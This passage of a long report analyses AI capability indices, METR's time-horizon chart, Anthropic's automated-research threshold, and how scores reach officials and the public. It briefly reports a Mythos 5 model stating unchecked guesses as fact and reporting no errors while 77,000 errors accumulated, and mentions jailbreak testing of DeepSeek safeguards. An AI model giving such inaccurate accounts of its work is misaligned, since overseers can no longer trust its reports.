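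Finally, Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. This is useful evidence against a few dramatic breakthroughs, but weaker evidence against many small improvements, which could add up to a large acceleration without anyone claiming a breakthrough. Anthropic also notes that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody noticed.

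Anthropic calls the four reasons independent, but the most important ones rely on its own staff's accounts of who or what did the research. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### Later models and the one-time jump

Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 came next. Neither scored higher than Mythos Preview on the AECI, so the slope ratios did not change. Mythos 5 set a new high in June, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had followed by September. The table gives the values Anthropic published in June and September.

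| Model | Published in | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | June | 158.91 | 156.19 to 162.84 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.29 | 157.32 to 165.39 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

In June, Anthropic argued that a feedback loop would push each new model further above the old trend. Mythos 5 was above that trend by about the same amount as Mythos Preview, which the company took as evidence that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. After Mythos 5.1, it drew the same conclusion more firmly, describing Mythos Preview's jump as "a one-time event" that had raised the whole trend line.

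On this reading, the slope ratio can be high without a lasting acceleration. If the score in the worked example goes back to rising by 1 point a month after month 27, and the breakpoint is at month 24, the ratio falls from 3.0 in month 27 to 1.7 in month 33 and 1.25 in month 48. If the rate of progress had doubled, the ratio would not fall below 2.

The published scores fit Anthropic's reading but do not rule out a doubling of the usual rate. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview, which came out two months earlier. If AECI points are about as large as public ECI points, the usual rate of about 13 points a year would add 2.2 points in two months, and double that rate would add 4.3. Mythos 5's interval covers both possibilities. The difference between the two models is more certain than their separate intervals suggest, because they share many benchmarks and some of their errors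 cancel out, but a gap of 2 points is still small for an index with such wide intervals.

Mythos 5's score illustrates the difficulty. It fell from 161.29 to 159.46 between June and September because Anthropic added data and recalculated the whole index. As Anthropic says, the 1.83-point drop is well within the error bars, but it equals almost three-quarters of Mythos 5.1's September lead over Mythos 5. The error bars also widened slightly, even though the number of data points behind the score rose from 67 to 97.

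Mixing values from different cards can change how models rank. Mythos 5's June score is higher than Opus 5's September score, but in the September calculation Opus 5 is ahead. The slope ratio uses only models that advance the frontier, so recalculating the index can change which models it includes as well as their scores.

Anthropic announced its next models on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company again found that its models had not crossed the threshold for automated research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter review of the models' system card, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the company's judgements on biological and misalignment risks but rejects its judgement on automated research, citing an estimate that METR had published a few days earlier.

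### An outside estimate close to the threshold

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main results. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

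METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Over a year, a ratio of 1.9 puts Anthropic's models roughly eleven months ahead of the old trend. Either steady faster growth or a single jump could produce that lead, so the estimate is compatible with Anthropic's account of a one-time jump. Results from later models are needed to tell whether the faster pace lasts.

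Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The baseline matters as much as the breakpoint. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, close to when Ho and colleagues found that the pace of progress across the industry had nearly doubled. An earlier baseline would be slower and make recent progress look much faster by comparison. Anthropic's rule supports METR's choice because it requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period of sustained progress.

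METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. This partly supports Anthropic's claim that human research was behind Mythos Preview.

80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Whether a given speedup crosses the threshold can depend on how one reads the rule. The policy sets the threshold at a doubling that is "substantially attributable" to automation. Anthropic's system cards describe it as a sustained, AI-attributable doubling, which could mean that AI must double the rate by itself. If overall progress were 2.2 times as fast and AI caused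 80% of the increase, the company would cross the threshold on the first reading but fall just short on the second, because AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.96 times its earlier level.

Anthropic's estimates were also close to the threshold. In August it said in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. According to the paper, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

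In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high.

Most readers cannot tell which side is right. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. This is a legitimate concern, especially when the risk at issue is rapid AI progress, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and few of the reasons for them.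 SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so the Attorney General could still seek it.

### Ruling out acceleration without proving its cause

Anthropic uses the index to rule out the possibility that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Such an acceleration should show up in the index, so a steady index suggests that it has not happened. If the index starts rising faster, the company needs other evidence to find the cause, because more staff, more computing or a good human idea can raise the slope just as automated research can.

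This reasoning works only if other conditions stay the same. If new ideas became so hard to find that progress would have slowed by half, but AI doubled researchers' effectiveness, the index would keep rising at its old rate despite AI's large contribution. This is realistic, since Anthropic wrote in September that internal use of AI had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress". Such a case would not meet the company's threshold, which also requires a doubling of the fastest earlier rate. A steady index can therefore help show that the threshold has not been crossed, but not that AI is contributing little.

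The test must also be sensitive enough to detect a doubling. With few models after the breakpoint and intervals of up to 11 points, the test could miss a real acceleration for months. False alarms are also possible, as Ho and colleagues' simulations showed.

### What remains when the tests are saturated

Anthropic used to have simpler evidence from a set of research tasks, such as speeding up a computing routine or training a small language model faster. It compared models' results with what a skilled person could achieve in a given time. A model that failed was unlikely to be capable of accelerating research. On one task, a 300-fold speed-up corresponded to 40 hours of human work, and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. By June, Mythos 5 fell short on only one task in the suite, writing a new compiler, where it scored 85.3% and needed 90%. Anthropic did not run the tasks for Mythos 5.1.

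Anthropic now relies most on its staff's experience of using the models. For Mythos 5, it also examined 886 everyday uses and listed typical mistakes. In 41 of those uses, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In one, it was monitoring a software release and reported no errors because it was searching for only one type, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. Examples like these give outsiders something concrete to judge. They are better evidence that the model cannot replace a researcher than that it cannot speed up a researcher's work, because researchers can correct many of its mistakes.

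A newer internal test, CoBench, gives a model Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved, and another model grades its answer. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 does not reach that level. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5.1 on CoBench but lower on the AECI. Anthropic thinks the difference may be a quirk of the test, because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations.

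METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release. The model did very well on a task with a clear numerical goal, training a small language model quickly on a limited budget. It performed below expert level in open-ended research and in judging arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers. METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own threshold.

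Anthropic also keeps internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, many of which are secret. This was already a problem in February, when the company's risk report relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and survey results, as METR noted. As models get better at everything outsiders can test, the decision depends more on non-public evidence.

### Other developers

Google DeepMind also tracks its progress with an internal capability index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organisational investment. Like Anthropic, the company had to explain an unusually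 high score with facts from outside the index. A month later the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

OpenAI has published a different kind of measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a record of its base models' pretraining loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. Unlike a benchmark score, it has no ceiling of 100%, so it can keep improving after ordinary tests are saturated. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing and data, would suggest a slowdown.

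A sevenfold change in loss does not mean sevenfold progress in capability. The loss covers only the first stage of training, and a small improvement in prediction can bring large gains on some tasks and almost none on others. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without OpenAI's code. The faster fall in loss also does not show what caused it, so a rule like Anthropic's would still need separate evidence of automation.

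Both companies' frameworks also refer to the overall pace of progress. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a critical level for models that have been used to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates, but it does not define that acceleration as a particular change in an index. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is more specific about its highest level of AI self-improvement. One indicator is a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

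OpenAI's indicator requires progress five times as fast as in 2024, and OpenAI has to decide what counts as a generation. Anthropic's threshold requires progress at twice the company's own fastest earlier rate, and Anthropic has to choose the benchmarks and the breakpoint. SB 53 requires both companies to follow their published frameworks but does not require their thresholds to match, so the same acceleration could bring new duties for only one of them.

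## How scores reach officials and the public

Most people, including most officials, learn about capability scores from charts, news reports and commentary. Publishers usually state a score's error bars, the test version and the kinds of task it covers, but people who pass the score on often leave these details out. There are many examples of this, but it is much less clear how far scores change what people believe or what governments do.

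A news article omitted several of METR's qualifications to its estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR had given a wide interval around its figure of 1.9 and had tentatively attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Two weeks later, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described the finding as a claim that AI might be accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, omitting the interval and crediting AI with the whole increase.

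The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, less than a year away. He warned that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks, but readers who saw only the title would have missed both caveats.

### METR's time horizon

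The best-known chart of AI progress shows METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that can be written as

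P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

where t is the human time for the task, H is the model's time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Suppose H is four hours and b is 0.7. The model should then succeed on 50% of four-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore only one hour.

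The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, though many readers mistake it for how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

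The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they leave out much of what makes office work slow.

METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a four-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of roughly two to six minutes on such tasks.

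### Current values and their errors

In late 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. One of the original researchers wrote that they could not tell whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

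The intervals are wide because most of the tasks are now too easy for leading models. When METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on its chart in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR then built a set of longer, more open-ended tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used for an update in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year.

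The choice of tasks also affects the values. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger task set, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%, and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026). The ratio of Opus 4.5's estimate to GPT-5's fell from about 2.1 to about 1.5, although neither model had changed.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how far these problems affect the trend by recalculating the results with allowance for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of 40 hours could then really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The analysis could not test for the bias in the trend that would arise if METR had given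 its harder tasks to more skilled people.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor may not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

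These results support using the chart to show the broad trend over several years, but offer little support for ranking two recent models or setting a legal threshold at a particular number of hours.

### From chart to headline

In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that METR's latest results had turned the mood "from feverish to panicked". METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 to its time-horizon chart five days earlier. The newsletter Natural 20 reported the model's time horizon as 14.5 hours and treated the upper end of the confidence interval, 98 hours, as a further sign of the model's ability. An interval that wide mainly shows that METR had too few long tasks to measure the model well.

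Six days after the Coast FM report, METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend held, but anyone who remembered the original Opus 4.6 estimate had a figure about a fifth too high.

METR found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months, which Coast FM described as AI getting "twice as good". An AI that can complete tasks twice as long does not do twice as much of a person's job, because its remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

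News reports of the November update also misstate the original trend. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the long-run trend in the original paper was a doubling about every seven months. The faster rate describes more recent models. A reader comparing four months then with 3.6 months now would think the pace had hardly changed.

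Newsroom America lists two articles as its sources, both its own summaries of the same MIT Technology Review report, so its readers get METR's results at least third-hand.

The reports also differ on what the update found. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged whether the evaluations were useful. Newsroom America reports that none of the evaluations was useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below" a year before. The summary of Faisal's article states that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement. Readers of that summary would miss the improvement, which may matter more to a regulator than the current level.

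A chart can circulate without a stated measure. In August 2026, Elon Musk posted a graph with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". Its blue bars rose from July 2023 to July 2026, but it had no vertical axis, and Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, could not establish whether the bars showed spending, data centres or test scores.

### Who uses the chart, and for what

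*How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the longest time horizon and that Wall Street investors study the time-horizon chart closely. Optimists use the chart to argue that human-level AI is near, while people worried about AI safety use it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. The article repeats a joke that the chart is holding up the global stock market, but doesn't test that idea. Investors also see sales figures and use the products themselves.

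METR's staff have tried to correct these readings. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people were reading too much into the graph.

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox suggests that a policymaker with time to follow only one indicator should arguably choose the METR chart. Fox adds that no benchmark translates perfectly into real-world effects. The advice is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether software agents are improving quickly, but the chart would be little help to an official concerned with biological weapons, because METR's tasks do not cover biology.

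The clearest account of a score changing someone's mind comes from an expert, Cotra, who works at METR. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made on 14 January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Within two months, Cotra saw the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 and concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. Cotra knew how wide the error bars were and did not take the exact number literally. By November the leading horizon was about one work week, near the top of the January range, although METR had since changed the tasks.

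Critics think the chart gets too much weight. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original paper exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of the longer tasks, which more closely resembled real work. It argues that METR's work would have had much less impact if it had publicised that result instead. The models in the paper are now old, but the gap between tidy tasks and real work persists.

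*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, time horizons calculated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's estimate for the leading model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central figure was about 12 minutes.

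Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because Naam converts one index into another and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. Some of the work may also have been impossible to complete as specified, an objection Naam discusses. But even if the ratio were five times too high, the calculated horizon would still be more than six times the internal one. An official who used the chart to predict how much office work AI could take over would be badly misled.

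Whether AI progress has sped up also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which lets developers train models intensively. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

Capability measures now also reach investors through company filings. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing said the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra interpreted METR's evidence to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. The filing thus gave prospective investors a judgement based partly on a capability index.

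### DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. The competition has 30 problems across two papers, so the difference was less than a fifth of a problem. The result supported a claim that R1 was about as good as o1 at this kind of mathematics.

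A week later, DeepSeek's app topped the download chart in Apple's US store, and shares of the chip maker Nvidia fell 17% in a day, a loss of nearly $600 billion in market value. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

The scores cannot explain this reaction on their own, because they had been public for a week. Much of the coverage concerned cost. Many reports attached a figure of about $5.6 million to R1, but DeepSeek had given that figure for the final training run of an earlier model, V3. The figure excluded previous research and experiments, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. Investors were asking whether AI companies would still need so many expensive chips, so the reports' failure to explain what the figure covered mattered more than any error bar on the mathematics score.

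The fall in Nvidia's shares is evidence about expected profits, but only weak evidence about whether people thought AI was dangerous. Governments that restricted DeepSeek's app in the following weeks mostly cited privacy and data security. Italy's data protection authority, for example, acted over the handling of personal data. A high score may have made the app popular enough for governments to notice, but the same restrictions would make sense for a weaker model that collected the same data.

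R1 came near the bottom of the Joint Research Centre's capability table because it ran out of tokens. An official who saw only that table would not have understood why the model caused such alarm.

### How governments compare models and countries

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model led on almost all the benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where that model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

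In a separate test of safeguards, CAISI used a common jailbreaking method and found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. This gap is much larger than the gap in ability, and it concerns a different kind of risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summarised the evaluation by saying that American AI dominated and DeepSeek was far behind. That summary suits a competition between countries, but the main finding for someone worried about misuse was that a somewhat weaker model had far weaker safeguards.

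CAISI has also described how far Chinese models are behind the American frontier as a time lag. Evaluators can calculate the lag by finding when the leading American model first reached the Chinese model's current score. The result is easy to understand, but errors in the score carry over into it. If the frontier rises by 13 index points a year, a Chinese model that is 8 points behind has a lag of about seven months. If that gap could be off by 4 points either way, the lag could be about four to eleven months.

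A lag in general ability can also differ from the lag in a particular skill or in actual use. A company may prefer a model that is seven months behind if it costs a tenth as much. According to The Record, the Republican chairs of two US House committees found in a November 2026 report that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work. Capability matters to that argument because companies would not adopt a useless model, but the case for restrictions rests on security and dependence.

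The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks trends in specific skills. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete without help was doubling roughly every eight months. This estimate applies the idea behind METR's time horizon to a skill that could cause harm, so a minister can learn more about hacking risk from it than from a general index.

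METR's chart also reaches governments through the International AI Safety Report, a review of research by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Fox calls the chart a key reference for that report. Such a review has room to explain methods and disagreements, so it can restore the qualifications that news reports omit, though ministers who read only a summary may still miss them. Officials can use these comparisons as evidence or ignore them, but no comparison automatically changes a company's legal duties.

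### The Mythos Preview score

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the AECI, and this gap produced the slope ratios of 1.86 to 4.3.

Some commentators turned these ratios into forecasts. One extrapolation took a speed-up of about three from the range, and assumed that the time horizon would accelerate as much as the index. The doubling time would then shrink from three months to one. It next converted the jump in the index into a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, a value that nobody had measured. Seven more doublings by the end of the year would give

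87 × 2⁷ = 11,136 hours

or more than five years of full-time work. With the old doubling time of three months, the same starting value would grow to only about 440 hours, or eleven working weeks. The forecast thus depended almost entirely on treating one unusual model as the start of a new trend. The extrapolation came with a warning that the scenario was unlikely and the numbers extremely uncertain, but "five-year tasks by December" is easier to repeat than the warning.

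Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above the earlier trend, which is within the error bars. That trend rose 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence that the acceleration had ended. It belongs to a less powerful line of models, and Mythos Preview had almost no time to help build it in nine days, unless the company had already been using Mythos Preview internally. Anthropic concluded from its later top models that the jump had been a one-time event, but METR's estimate for the period since October 2025 would also fit steady faster growth. In November, METR's updated chart put GPT-6 Astra at about one work week, less than half the starting value of April's extrapolation.

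### The June 2026 export-control directive

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals. The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from Lutnick. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company's other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

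The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's account. In that account, officials were concerned about reported jailbreaks, which are ways to get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other AI models. According to The Standing, the letter gave no details of the jailbreak.

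According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis for the order was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters to firms that sell chip technology to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that this letter relied on rules about foreign military-intelligence users and on a finding of unacceptable risk. It considers a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers.

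None of these accounts mentions an index value, a leaderboard position or a benchmark threshold, but the letter is secret, so a score could have influenced the officials. The order singled out Anthropic's two most powerful models, and Mayer Brown considers that their reported offensive capabilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis. But those capabilities are hacking abilities, which a general index measures poorly, and the stated trigger for the order was a possible failure of safeguards.

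Digital Policy Alert records that the Commerce Department revoked the directive on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, under which a licence was "no longer required" for either model. The models had not become less capable in 18 days, so a high capability score would not explain both the order and its withdrawal well, and a dispute over safeguards fits the timing better.

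### What surveys can show

A score can lead someone to believe that AI is more capable than they thought, that it is more dangerous, or that the government should regulate it more strictly. One of these beliefs can change without the others. A programmer who reads that AI can do a week's work may be impressed but not afraid, and a person who fears AI may oppose a new law because they distrust the government.

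Even people who use AI every day can misjudge its capability. The Star describes a randomised trial in which METR gave software developers AI coding tools for some of their tasks. The developers estimated that the tools made them about 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. A survey of these developers would therefore have measured their impression of AI's usefulness and got the direction of the effect wrong. In a follow-up in early 2026, METR estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20% faster.

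No known survey experiment has shown people a composite index or leaderboard and then measured all three beliefs. The closest studies use other information about AI. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 US adults different forecasts of when highly capable AI would arrive. The forecasts made people somewhat more worried about losing jobs to automation, but hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. This suggests that more alarming information about AI capability doesn't necessarily increase support for policy, at least on employment.

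In three online experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 participants news headlines about existential risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias and false information. These headlines described the danger directly, whereas people looking at a chart of test results have to infer any danger themselves.

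The claim that scores affect public opinion is an inference from press coverage and anecdotes. A direct test would randomly assign people to see no chart, a chart with error bars and an explanation, or the same chart without either. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% support for regulation in two of these groups would take about 1,600 people in each, by the usual statistical standards. Researchers would also need to ask again some weeks later, since people may soon forget a chart they saw once.

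### Events that changed opinion without an index

Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His resignation and warning gave the public a reason to worry that did not depend on which model ranked first. The warning also concerned the conduct of companies, which capability scores do not measure. The surge in attention does not show how many people changed their views on regulation.

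In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gave the speed of AI's progress in mathematics that year as a major reason. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away.

A proof of a famous conjecture is easier to interpret than a two-point rise in an index. Mathematicians had already tried and failed to solve the same problem, often for decades, and a computer can check many of the proofs. There is no weighting to dispute, and a later recalculation will not lower the result. But the public hears mostly about the problems that AI solved, so it learns little about how often AI fails, and models have improved fastest on checkable work such as proofs. People who infer from these proofs that AI can run a company or design a weapon are overgeneralizing, as are readers of METR's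 chart who think that a model with a week-long time horizon can replace an office worker.

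## How a threshold could use scores despite their errors

An imprecise score can still be useful in law if the rule specifies how to treat models near the threshold. Researchers have proposed using a score only to decide which models need further tests, tying it to a particular harm, combining it with other conditions, or replacing it with a profile of separate abilities.

### An invented threshold at 160

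A hypothetical law might impose extra duties on every model that scores at least 160 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.1 at 161.98, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00, and Claude Mythos 5 at 159.46, with an interval from 156.30 to 165.46. The law would cover Mythos 5.1 but not Mythos 5, although their intervals overlap by more than seven points.

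If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 15% chance that Mythos 5.1's true value is below the threshold of 160. The lower end of its interval is 3.78 points below its score, which is 1.96 standard errors on a bell curve, so one standard error is about 1.93 points. The threshold is 1.98 points below the score, or 1.03 standard errors. The interval is lopsided, and calculating the standard error from its full width instead gives a 24% chance. For Mythos 5, the same two methods give a 43% and a 41% chance that the true value is above the threshold.

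The law would also have covered Mythos 5 in June but not in September, even though the model had not changed, because Anthropic added data and recalculated the index. Anthropic had scored the model at 161.29 before the recalculation.

Legislators could build a margin into the rule. If the law covered only models 95% certain to be above 160, a model with Mythos 5.1's downward error would need a score of about 163 to be covered. If it exempted only models 95% certain to be below 160, a model with Mythos 5's upward error would need a score under about 155 to be exempt. Every AECI value that Anthropic published for its leading models in June and September falls between 155 and 163, so the first rule would cover none of those models and the second would cover all of them.

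Whether a threshold should err toward covering too many models or too few depends on how much harm each mistake does. With a 41% to 43% chance that Mythos 5 is above the threshold, covering it makes sense if missing a dangerous model does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition is easy to meet if the law only requires more tests, and harder if it blocks the model's release.

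### A cheap screen before expensive tests

A general score is therefore best suited to deciding which models to examine more closely. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. It lets a developer skip intensive tests for dangerous abilities while three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a set level on every general benchmark on a list, such as MMLU and HumanEval.
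- It scores below a set level on every cheap test related to a danger, such as questions about laboratory protocols.
- The developer has not trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the developer must run the intensive tests and adopt matching safeguards, and must halt development or release if the safeguards are not ready. The developer repeats the tests for any model trained with four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months. The condition on training data could catch specialised biological tools that a general index misses.

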